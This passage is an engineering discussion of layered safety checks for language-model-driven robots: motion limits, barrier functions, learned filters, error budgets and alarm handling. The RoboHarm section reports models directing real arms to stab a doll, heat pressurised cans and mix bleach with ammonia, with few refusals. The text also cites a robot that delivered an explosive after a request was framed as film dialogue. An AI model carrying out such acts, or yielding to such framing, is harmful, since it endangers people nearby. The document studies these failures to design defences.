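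Current evidence gives little reason to let a general model decide which steps are irreversible. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen2-VL had almost no ability to recognise irreversible states when asked directly. A simple classifier using image features from a pretrained network did much better on the same tasks but failed on different kinds of task. Newer models may well do better, but until someone shows that they do, an engineer can list the irreversible skills by hand and treat unfamiliar ones as irreversible.

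Sometimes the robot can do a small part of an irreversible step and check the result before a mistake does much damage. For example, it can pour a spoonful of liquid, check where it went, and then pour the rest. Cutting is harder to divide this way because the last useful images come before the blade touches the food. The software can use those images to check the blade's position and, if it has a world model, to predict the result of the cut, as UPS does.

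## Physical limits that apply whatever the model decides

Once a chunk has passed every earlier check, the motor controller is the last place where software can change the movement. It measures the joints hundreds of times a second, so it can react within milliseconds, long before an action model computes its next chunk. It applies the same simple, fixed rules to every command, whether sensible or disastrous.

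Suppose the bowl catches on the microwave's door frame. The usual limits help to different degrees:

| Limit | What it does | Effect on the caught bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Rejects targets outside an allowed region | None, because the door frame lies inside the region |
| Speed | Caps how fast the hand or a joint may move | The bowl hits the frame more gently |
| Force or torque | Caps how hard the motors push | The arm may stop pushing before the bowl cracks |
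| Collision detection | Halts the arm when measured and expected torque differ | The arm halts shortly after contact |
| Emergency stop | Brakes the motors or cuts their power when a person presses a button | The arm halts if somebody reacts in time |

Speed matters most in an impact because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. An arm and bowl with a moving mass of 4 kg carry 2 joules at 1 m/s but 0.125 joules at 0.25 m/s.

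Not every robot has all of these limits. The π0.5 robots, for example, ran without collision detection. An emergency stop should still work if the computer running the model crashes, so it needs its own circuit. Stopping is not always safe, because a humanoid that loses motor power falls over.

### The industrial standard

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 covers complete robot installations. The International Organization for Standardization published the current, third edition of Part 1 in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The identical British version, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), replaces the withdrawn 2011 edition. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the new edition spells out functional-safety requirements that the old one only implied. Functional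 safety concerns how dependably a protective function, such as a stop, works when a sensor or wire fails.

Part 1 of the ISO standard sets requirements for safe design, risk reduction and the information that comes with the robot. Its scope excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore covers an arm that loads parts in a factory but not a household robot that loads a microwave. A manufacturer can't cite compliance with it as sufficient evidence that a robot is safe in a kitchen.

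### A speed limit that depends on distance

A fixed speed limit has to be low enough for the most dangerous spot in the room, so the robot moves more slowly than necessary everywhere else. A control barrier function instead sets the limit based on the remaining distance to a hazard.

Take a robot hand moving straight towards a wall. Let $d$ be its distance from the wall and $d_{\min}$ the closest it may come. The barrier function is

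$$h=d-d_{\min},$$

and the hand is safe as long as $h\ge 0$. If the hand approaches at speed $u$, then $h$ shrinks at the same rate, so $\dot h=-u$. The safety condition limits how fast it may shrink:

$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h,\qquad\text{which here means}\qquad u\le\gamma h.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the hand may use up the distance it has left. The software then picks the speed closest to the commanded one that satisfies the condition:

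$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u\,\le\,\gamma h}\,(u-u_{\text{cmd}})^2=\min(u_{\text{cmd}},\,\gamma h).$$

With a minimum distance of 10 cm, $\gamma=2$ per second and a commanded speed of 0.4 m/s, this gives:

| Distance from wall | $h$ | Highest allowed speed | Speed carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 30 cm | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
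| 10 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The command passes unchanged until the hand is 30 cm from the wall. From there $h$ decays as $0.2\,e^{-2t}$, so one second later the hand is 12.7 cm away and still slowing. Commands to move away from the wall always pass.

The guarantee depends on frequent updates. If the speed stays constant for an interval $\Delta t$, $h$ becomes $h(1-\gamma\Delta t)$, which is negative whenever $\gamma\Delta t$ exceeds 1. In this example, where $\gamma=2$, 500 updates a second make $\gamma\Delta t$ 0.004. With $\gamma=4$ and one update per half-second chunk, $\gamma\Delta t$ is 2, and a hand 20 cm short of the limit could end up 20 cm past it. The filter therefore belongs in the fast loop of the motor controller. The arm must also be able to decelerate at $\gamma u$ to follow the speed limit. With $\gamma=2$, that is 0.8 m/s² at 0.4 m/s, which a heavily loaded arm may not manage.

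A whole arm needs one such condition for every pair of link and obstacle. The software looks for joint speeds that satisfy all of these conditions and are as close as possible to the command. Sometimes no joint speeds satisfy them all, for instance when two people approach from opposite sides, so the engineer has to define a fallback in advance.

Corrections are also useful to the planner. If the controller cuts every command near the wall without reporting it, the robot stalls and the layers above have no record of why, much as in the timeouts that Jedlicki and colleagues recorded. A message such as "movement limited, 8 cm short" would let the planner choose another place to put the bowl.

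### How the margin grows with uncertainty

The formula needs the distance to the wall, and the robot has only an estimate of it, $\hat d$. If the estimate is wrong by at most $e$, the true distance is at least $\hat d-e$, and the safe limit becomes

$$u\le\gamma\,(\hat d-e-d_{\min}).$$

Suppose the software leaves out $e$ and the cameras place the wall 12 cm too far away. The hand's target is then 2 cm inside the real wall. The hand touches the surface at 0.04 m/s, because the speed limit has almost reached zero, and keeps pushing until it reaches the force limit. With an error of 30 cm, it would hit the wall at the full 0.4 m/s.

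The margin should depend on how much the estimates vary. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, a margin of $3.09\,\sigma$ is large enough for 99.9% of estimates. That is 3.1 cm for a standard deviation of 1 cm and 15.5 cm for one of 5 cm. Added to a minimum distance of 10 cm, the larger margin keeps the hand 25.5 cm from the estimated wall, so it can't pick up a bowl 20 cm from that wall. Allowing slow contact under a strict force limit is often better than widening the margin until the robot can't do its job.

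A moving person adds two more terms. If the person approaches at speed $p$ and the position data are $\tau$ seconds old, the limit is

$$u\le\gamma\,(\hat d-e-p\tau-d_{\min})-p.$$

With $p=0.5$ m/s, $\tau=0.2$ s, $e=5$ cm and the earlier constants, the hand may approach at up to 1 m/s when the person is a metre away. At 40 cm the limit is −0.2 m/s, so the hand has to retreat. If the software used only the images taken once per half-second chunk, the data could be half a second old and the delay term alone would be 25 cm.

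Real errors often don't follow a normal distribution, so an engineer can record them and use conformal prediction instead of assuming one. The probability that a new error will be no larger than the largest of 400 recorded errors is at least 400/401, or 99.75%. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. At 99.75%, about 25 errors a day would still be larger than any recorded. Most would only use up part of the minimum distance, but a robot near people needs either far more recordings or a second sensor. The second sensor matters most when the vision system misses a person altogether, because a margin around the wall can't protect somebody whose position isn't in the calculation.

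### Learned filters for hazards without a formula

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. For example, a robot that pulls a bowl from under a stack of plates may topple the stack, but that risk is hard to write as a function $h$ of joint angles. A learned safety filter instead estimates the danger from camera images.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes one that uses a world model. The world model compresses the images into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers, and predicts the next state $z'$ for a proposed action. Each state has a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative in a failure. A trained network then estimates the lowest margin the robot will meet from here on if it acts as safely as it can. In simplified form, this safety value is

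$$V(z)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\;\max_{u}V(z')\Bigr\}.$$

The world model's predictions are unreliable in situations it has little data on, and they may well show a safe outcome where the plates would fall. The filter therefore also computes a disagreement score $D$ for the predictions. If $D$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the filter assigns the transition a fixed negative margin, as if it were a known failure. The filter blocks the action model's proposal if $D$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ or if the safety value of the next state is at most a small margin $\delta$. A separate policy, trained to keep the robot safe, then supplies the movement.

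Because $V$ includes later states, the filter can intervene before the robot reaches the unfamiliar one. Here is the calculation with invented numbers and $\delta=0.1$:

| Proposed movement | Margin just afterwards | Best value reachable later | Safety value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling the bowl | 0.5 | −1.0 (only unfamiliar states) | −1.0 | Blocked |
| Let go and lift off the top plate | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Allowed |

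Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\varepsilon$ from held-out recordings so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. As with the failure detectors, this limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't bound the share of dangers that the filter misses. The filter can miss a danger when models trained on the same recordings agree on a wrong prediction. It is also likely to flag safe situations, because it treats unfamiliar ones as unsafe, and a harmless green towel may be as unfamiliar as a tottering stack.

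In a new kitchen, every available movement might lead to an unfamiliar state. The safety policy is then no more trustworthy than the action model, since it relies on the same world model, so a learned filter can't replace the fixed limits below it.

### Mistakes that break no physical limit

A motor controller can prevent a collision but not the delivery of the wrong medicine. Suppose two identical bottles stand 5 cm apart on a shelf and the robot takes the wrong one to a patient. It moves slowly, touches nothing else and hands the bottle over gently. No rule about speed, force or distance can distinguish this movement from the correct one, because the difference is in the label. Likewise, in simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a Claude model brought a knife to a toddler, and it could have done so without hitting anything.

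An engineer can enforce a few such rules by limiting where the robot can reach. A locked drawer keeps the robot away from dangerous medicines, and a forbidden zone around the cabinet can stay in force until a nurse approves the step. These barriers work because a person decided in advance where the danger is. If a vision-language model draws the zone from camera images and misreads a label, it puts the zone in the wrong place, and the controller enforces it there.

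### Why a refusal is a weak last barrier

RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve published in September 2026, gives little support for relying on the model itself to decline a dangerous order. Three models controlled a pair of real robot arms, and each model received each of five hazardous instructions 20 times. The models explicitly refused on safety grounds in 22 of the 300 trials (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*).

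In the next table, the last column is a suggestion for a barrier outside the model. Robocurve did not test these barriers.

| Scene | Completed by GPT-6 Astra | Completed by Claude Fable 5.1 | Possible outside barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing a baby doll | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Locked holder for blades |
| Compressed-air can and burner | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Burner that needs a person's approval |
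| Screwdriver and toaster | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Power cut while the arm is near |
| Power bank and pot of water | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | Forbidden zone above the water |
| Pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Separate, locked storage |

Fable refused the doll scene all 20 times and refused none of the other 80 trials on safety grounds. Its refusals evidently covered an obvious act of violence but not danger from pressure, electricity or chemicals. The wording may have contributed, since the doll instruction used the word "stab", while the chemical one only asked the robot to pour both containers into the same cup.

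A low completion rate also doesn't show that a model is cautious. In *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026), Astra completed 60 of 100 trials but attempted 97. It refused the other three, two of them for safety reasons. MolmoAct2, a VLA model, completed only 6 of 100, mostly because it couldn't do the tasks, and it has no way to refuse in words.

The test was small, with one wording per scene. The surviving records don't fully show whether every appliance had power or what every container held. A "completed" trial therefore shows that the robot carried out the movements, but not that anything would have burned or exploded.

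RoboHarm tests whether models refuse harmful orders, not whether they are uncertain. Its instructions were fairly clear, so a planner could have been correctly confident about what the user wanted. A check like KnowNo's would then have found a single plausible step and let the robot proceed without asking the user. An uncertainty score doesn't measure whether the step is harmful, so a robot needs a separate check for harm.

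Ordinary motion limits would also fail to stop the actions in most of these scenes, since pouring a liquid or lowering a power bank into a pot takes no unusual speed or force. Popular AI recommends authorization, interlocks, motion limits and emergency stops below the model. Authorization and interlocks would probably provide most of the protection here. An earlier journal study, reported by Lindahl (2025), also found that every model tested failed when people asked for harmful acts. It called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

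### Context above, fixed limits below

A *Science Robotics* paper from April 2026 argues that fixed limits are no longer enough on their own. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), first author Alexander Robey says that robots could once shut down at preset limits because engineers could foresee most risks. Robots that follow open-ended instructions meet situations nobody foresaw. For example, the movement that safely pours hot water into a mug is harmful if somebody's hand is there.

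Robey and colleagues propose three safeguards: explicit rules in the model's prompt, safety checkpoints at several stages of the system, and training data that include information about safety. The rules and the training both act through the model, so neither protects against hazards the model fails to notice. A model that overlooks the hand will still pour, even if its prompt includes a rule against scalding people. They also cite a case in which a model directed a robot to deliver an explosive device because the instructions were framed as film dialogue. Checkpoints are therefore the most promising of the three, provided that they use information the model doesn't control.

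Google DeepMind takes a similar layered approach. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which takes its examples from Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the company's newer VLA model, from November 2026, as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety.

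Google DeepMind's models are also designed to stop the robot when they detect a person entering its area, but the company describes this as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Anyone who uses such a robot near people therefore needs a separate, safety-rated sensor that can stop the motors without relying on the model.

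## Combining checks: error budgets, false alarms and delay

Every check described so far misses some errors, so a robot that works around people will probably need several. Each additional check brings false alarms and delay, so an engineer has to consider the whole job when setting the thresholds.

### Dividing a permitted failure rate

Let $E_i$ be the event that layer $i$ makes an error during a job and no check catches it. The probability that at least one such error gets through is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

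$$P(E_1\text{ or }E_2\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }E_n)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(E_i).$$

If each of four layers errs on at most 5% of jobs, then by the union bound at most 20% of jobs fail, however the errors depend on each other. Assuming independent errors lowers this limit only slightly, to $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%. If all four layers always erred on the same jobs, only 5% would fail. *CompCPZ* (2026) uses the union bound to combine separate conformal guarantees for the parts of a language-guided manipulation task.

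The shares of the error budget can differ. An engineer might allow 3% for the plan, where asking a question causes little disruption, and 10% for the movement, where a tighter limit would stop the robot constantly. Smaller shares need more data, because conformal prediction with $N$ examples cannot guarantee an error rate below $1/(N+1)$. A 5% limit needs at least 19 examples. Splitting 5% evenly among four layers leaves 1.25% each, which needs at least 79 examples per layer. With only 79, the single worst example sets the layer's threshold.

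As with KnowNo's plans, the shares must apply to whole jobs. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) studies modular robots that make hundreds of decisions per episode, and sets a single 10% limit for the whole episode, covering every option the robot considers. Covering every option also protects the choice of the best-looking one, which would otherwise favour overly optimistic estimates.

An error budget is an upper limit, so the actual error rate can be lower. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests in 108 navigation scenarios, each repeated with error budgets of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The robot never collided, and the 10% budget cut the average number of sensor scans from 144 to 130. But with zero collisions in 108 runs at the 1% budget, the true collision rate could still be as high as 2.7%, so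 the test cannot confirm that the robot stayed within that budget.

In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) work backwards from the permitted probability of a costly outcome for the whole system. They measure how the later modules use an uncertainty score, then derive the requirements the score must meet. Their examples are a self-driving system and a runway monitor, but the approach also applies to robots that act on language model plans. For example, if either bowl would do, the planner's uncertainty about which one to use doesn't affect the outcome, and a strict threshold would only make the robot ask unnecessary questions.

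### Checks that miss the same errors

If two independent checks look for the same error and each misses 10% of cases, both miss it in 1%. Multiplying the miss rates gives the wrong answer when the checks share a weakness. Suppose neither check can detect 8% of the errors, for instance because a label is unreadable, and each independently misses about 2.2% of the rest. Each check still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 8.04%. Multiplying also makes no sense when the checks look for different errors, since even a perfect force limit does not catch a wrong plan.

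*OGAM* (2026) tests a monitor that uses a VLA model's attention to objects in the scene. One readout indicates whether the attempt is on track, and another whether it is completed.

| Action model | On-track readout alone | Completion readout alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 63% | 72% | 90% | 87% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67% | 67% | 89% | 87% |
| UniVLA | 96% | 72% | 99% | 96% |

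For the first two models, the readouts together caught nearly as many failures as independent checks would have. For UniVLA, the second readout caught no additional failures. The observed false-stop rate was 3 to 5%.

Checks built on the same vision-language model are more likely to fail together. *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three gates. The first gathers facts about the scene, the second checks whether the current step can start and whether it worked, and the third checks whether the results of earlier steps still hold. GPT-4o extracts the visual facts for all three. If it describes a closed microwave door as open, the later gates can pass because of the same error.

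UPS has a similar weakness, since Yuan and colleagues used Gemini models both to describe the predicted outcomes and to judge them. They note that such judges tend to accept plausible but wrong actions. A second prompt to the same model is therefore a poor backup. A switch on the microwave door or a force sensor in the robot's wrist would fail for different reasons. To measure how often two checks miss the same failures, an engineer can run both on the same 100 recorded failures. If each misses ten, they would have about one miss in common if they were independent, and all ten if they shared the same weakness.

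Some pairs of checks are useful because they measure different things. Lyu and colleagues combine a step that chooses among ten movements with a monitor that measures how far the model's internal state is from normal. The first step always chooses a movement, even when all ten are bad, so only the monitor can indicate that the robot should stop.

### Experiments across several layers

Joint calibration uses one error budget for all components instead of dividing it among them. UPS, for example, has a single 15% limit for the action model and the judge together. The drawback is that a poor score doesn't show which component caused it.

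Lu and colleagues removed their gates one at a time and ran 100 simulated episodes for each version, with π0.5 as the action model and one disturbance per episode, such as a pot that shifts after the robot has lifted a can. The full system succeeded in 60% of episodes, and removing any gate lowered the success rate. Removing the gate that checks earlier results lowered it most, to 48%. In a kitchen, that gate would detect that the microwave door had swung shut while the robot was fetching the bowl. With 100 episodes per version, the 12-point gap could still be due to chance, but a drop makes sense because a check limited to the current step would miss the closed door until the robot needed it open.

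On real robots, the system raised π0.5's successes from 12 to 17 out of 30. It helped least with plugging in a network cable, where most of the remaining failures involved a plug that was aligned but not fully seated. Better checks on the plan cannot make the insertion more precise. Neither study varied the strictness of each check to find the best way to divide an error budget among them.

### Counting false alarms

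Suppose a check wrongly fires 2% of the time and runs 50 times during a job. If the runs are independent, it interrupts

$$1-0.98^{50}=64\%$$

of good jobs. To interrupt only 5%, it could fire wrongly just 0.1% of the time. Successive scores usually resemble each other, so real alarms cluster and interrupt fewer jobs than this. A threshold set on the highest score of each attempt takes the clustering into account. Several checks still add up, though. Four checks that each interrupt 5% of good jobs can together interrupt up to 20%.

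The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the robot fails. The next table covers 1,000 steps with a detector that catches 90% of failures.

| Steps that fail | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 5% | 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

As the robot improves, an unchanged detector becomes less useful, because most of its alarms interrupt good work.

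In the second row, the detector produces 2.1 false alarms for every real one. It is worth having only if a caught failure saves more than 2.1 times what a false alarm costs. A broken bowl easily meets that condition, but a few seconds of delay may not. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, turn this comparison into a limit on the false-alarm rate. In simplified form it is

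$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot d\cdot\frac{\text{saving per caught failure}}{\text{cost per false alarm}},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail and $d$ the share of failures detected. They applied it to simulated robots that respond to an alarm by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford only 2.0 to 3.3% false alarms. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes, so stopping a failure at once saved at most about a fifth of what a false alarm cost.

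Real monitors did worse. They passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing, but when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured cost instead, none of 15 comparisons showed a benefit over never intervening. Their cost model counts time and resets, and every failure in the data was a timeout. The limit would be much higher if the model included breakages or injuries. The result is a strong argument against resetting at every alarm when failures are harmless, but it is weak evidence about robots whose failures can cause harm, such as one carrying hot soup.

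Responding to an alarm can also ruin an attempt that was going well. *MOON* (2026) describes a simulated navigation robot that clears its memory when a monitor flags it as lost. In one set of tests, 29% of alarms came during attempts that would have succeeded. Clearing the memory ruined half of those attempts and rescued 29% of the ones that would have failed, a net gain of about six successes per 100 alarms. With the same alarms, a trained recovery policy raised the net gain to about 18 by rescuing more attempts and ruining slightly fewer.

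### The people who answer

Little direct evidence shows how people cope with frequent questions from these robots. The tests of KnowNo and ENCP assumed that the robots' questions were answered correctly. Feliren and colleagues argue, citing research on human–automation teams, that a warning should encourage appropriate reliance rather than blind trust or constant intervention.

The error budget should include a share for the person's wrong answers, as it does for errors in any other layer. In KnowNo, the robot asked for help in 67% of the office kitchen tasks. If 5% of the answers had been wrong, the failure rate would have risen by up to 3.4 percentage points. If 20% had been wrong, it would have risen by up to 13 points, almost as much as the planner's entire 15% error limit.

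False alarms may increase that share. If only a third of alarms are real, a person who presses "continue" every time is right two times out of three and soon has little reason to look. An engineer can reduce the burden by having the system ask all its questions before the robot starts, storing lasting preferences and limiting the number of questions per hour. Limiting the size of the option set has a less predictable effect. Feliren and colleagues found that the same limit led to different numbers of questions with different planners.

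### Fitting checks into the available time

The slowest check that fits depends on what the robot is doing.

| Time available | Checks that fit |
|---|---|
| Control cycle, about 1–20 ms | Limits on position, speed and force; very small learned monitors |
| Between action chunks, about 0.1–1 s | Internal-feature detectors, denoising acceleration, spread among samples, RoboMonitor (0.2 s) |
| Between steps, several seconds | The planner's multiple-choice question, Guardian with written reasoning (4.3 s) |
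| Before the job, up to a minute | Search over whole plans (24–33 s for VINE) |
| In the background | GPT-4o's judgement of the video (14 s) |

A check that uses the action model's internal features gets new inputs only once per chunk, however fast it runs. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) avoids this with a small, separate monitor that uses recent camera images, robot states and actions. The monitor takes less than a millisecond, so it could run while a chunk is in progress. A version without camera images performed worst, so the camera's frame rate still limits how soon the monitor can detect a slip.

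Some checks fit naturally at the moment the action model computes a new chunk. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) describes a gate that checks for corrupted camera images at that point. With the model SmolVLA, the gate reacted to 91% of disruptions, nearly always at the first opportunity, but it also fired in 26.5% of undisturbed episodes. With another model, GR00T, it fired in 12.5% of undisturbed episodes and missed most cases of fog and motion blur.

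*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* recommends calling the planner every 4 to 8 seconds, which loses very little performance compared with calling it more often. A check that runs only with those calls leaves the robot unobserved for up to 8 seconds, so a faster check has to run between calls.

#### What to do while a slow check runs

The robot can keep working during a check if its next movements are easy to undo. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a video monitor with non-blocking calls, in which the software sends the question and carries on without waiting. The answer therefore refers to the scene as it was when the question was sent. A hand moving at 10 cm per second travels 1.4 m during a 14-second call.

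Before a step that cannot be undone, the robot should wait for the check's result in a stable position. It can rest the bowl on the counter or tilt the jug upright. Freezing in the middle of pouring would make the spill bigger. Starting the check early can avoid most of the wait. If Guardian takes 4.3 seconds to confirm a grasp and the next irreversible movement is 6 seconds away, the robot does not need to stop.

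A compromise is to execute less of the chunk. *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026) predicts how the robot and objects will move and commits only to the first part of the chunk, which can be none of it, for which the error should stay within a tolerance. Calibration uses the worst error in each episode, so one hard-to-predict contact can shorten the committed part everywhere. Very short parts also lose some of the stability that chunks provide.

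A fast check can trigger a slow one. Suppose each catches 90% of failures with 10% false alarms, their errors are independent, and the robot stops only if both fire. In the earlier case, where 5% of steps fail, the share of alarms that are real rises from 32% with one check to 81% with both, but the share of failures missed rises from 10% to 19%. This suits frequent, harmless failures. Before a dangerous movement, either alarm should be enough to stop the robot.

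### Matching the response to the cause

An alarm helps only if the robot's response addresses the cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | Useful response | Response that would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two bowls fit the request | Ask the user | More training data |
| Incapability | None of the predicted movements works | Choose another step or call an operator | Ask which bowl the user meant |
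| Unfamiliar scene | Internal features lie far from the training data | Slow down, stop or call an operator | Run the same action model again |
| Missing evidence | A cupboard door hides the bowl | Take images from another angle | Guess from the old image |
| Lost result | The microwave door has swung shut | Restore it, then continue | Start the whole plan again |

The last two rows come from LOGIV's design. When the facts are unclear, LOGIV takes up to three more observations and stops if the facts remain unclear. Without this handling, the share of disturbed conditions it restored fell from 72% to 59%. When an earlier result no longer holds, LOGIV plans only the missing repair. Replanning everything instead raised the number of valid steps the robot repeated from 0.2 to 1.6 per episode. Lu and colleagues also limit each failure to three rounds of repair.

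The best response can depend on the moment as well as the cause. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored simulated robots to many points in an attempt and tried different continuations. In one set of 66 failed attempts, 14 contained a point from which simply continuing would have worked at least half the time. Adding a fixed recovery movement, in which the robot paused, put down anything it was holding and drew back its hand, raised the number to 34. In other conditions, the same movement made success less likely. An engineer therefore has to test each response with the action model that will use it.

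#### Act, Think or Abstain

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, built a system that chooses among three responses before the robot moves. It takes internal features for the image and the instruction from the action model and compares them with three clusters of familiar examples. The distance to the nearest cluster is the score, and a small network turns it into a decision:

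- **Act:** the situation is familiar, so the robot starts.
- **Think:** the model describes the scene and possible subgoals. The software adds this text to the instruction and computes the score again. If the situation now counts as familiar, the robot starts, and otherwise it declines.
- **Abstain:** the robot declines the task.

They tested it on a small real arm with 90 attempts per method.

| Test | Successes without the system | Successes with it | Attempts carried out with it |
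|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 |
| Familiar instructions, new distracting objects | 11 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 15 |
| New objects or ambiguous instructions | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 5 |

Without the system, 50 attempts failed. With it, the robot carried out 50 attempts and failed in two. It declined the other 40, of which 34 would have failed. In simulation, 641 of 682 refusals prevented a failure. On LIBERO, the system told good attempts from bad ones with a balanced accuracy of 84%, against 76% for SAFE. This is good evidence for checking a task before starting it.

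The evidence that the system picks the right kind of response is weaker. The system responds to the degree of unfamiliarity, not its cause. The third test group mixes new objects with ambiguous instructions, and the robot declines both, although it could have resolved the ambiguous instructions by asking a question.

The training examples for "Think" are also artificial, and none records a case in which reasoning helped. Izzo and colleagues made them by blending the features of successful and failed attempts in random proportions, using a distribution that favours the extremes. About 41% of the blends are at least nine-tenths success or nine-tenths failure, so many "Think" examples look almost the same as examples of the other two classes.

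The check delays the first movement by 0.5 seconds for "Act" and 1.6 seconds for "Think". It runs once, so it can't react if somebody moves the bowl afterwards. A robot would still need a monitor during the task.

### When a calibrated threshold stops being valid

Even small differences between the calibration jobs and new ones can make a conformal threshold miss its target. *MOON*'s monitor had a false-alarm rate of 13.0% in new buildings against a target of 10%, and 8.0% on a second dataset against a target of 7.5%. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when an attempt lasts longer than 95% of the successful calibration attempts. On a sorting task, it wrongly flagged 16.1% of successes instead of about 5%.

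Larger changes remove the guarantee altogether. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) calibrates a planner's choice of routes to what a damaged robot can still do. Its guarantee does not extend to new combinations of missions or to robots with worse damage than those in the calibration set, although a guarantee would probably be most useful in those cases.

One remedy is to adjust the threshold during use, as *CoCoNav* (2026) does for robots in crowds. A basic version of the idea is

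$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(m_t-\varepsilon),$$

where $q_t$ is the threshold, $m_t$ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, each miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and each success lowers it by 0.01, so it settles where one prediction in ten misses. This controls only the long-run average. It also needs to know about each miss. A robot can see where a pedestrian went, but may never find out that the user wanted the other bowl.

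Calibrating on whole attempts, as KnowNo and ENCP do, allows for dependence between time steps, but the robot's responses can still break the guarantee. When a helper corrects the route, the robot reaches places it would not have reached alone. Feliren and colleagues therefore warn that their coverage result does not apply to assisted routes. KnowNo's proof does cover assisted attempts, because it includes the person's correct answers from the start.

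Updating one layer can invalidate thresholds both above and below it:

| Change | Thresholds to recalibrate |
|---|---|
| New planner | Its own option sets, plus detectors on the action model, which now receives differently worded steps |
| New action model | Success estimates above it, and every score based on its features or samples |
| New verifier | Acceptance thresholds and limits on retries |
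| Moved camera | Every check that uses its images |
| New check at an upper layer | Checks below it, because different jobs now reach them |

Software can enforce this by storing the version of every layer with each threshold and refusing to use the threshold when a version changes.

An engineer can save some of the work by running stored images through the new action model to get new scores without moving the robot. But the recorded successes and failures came from the old model, which may have dropped a bowl that the new one would hold, so any threshold that depends on outcomes needs new attempts.
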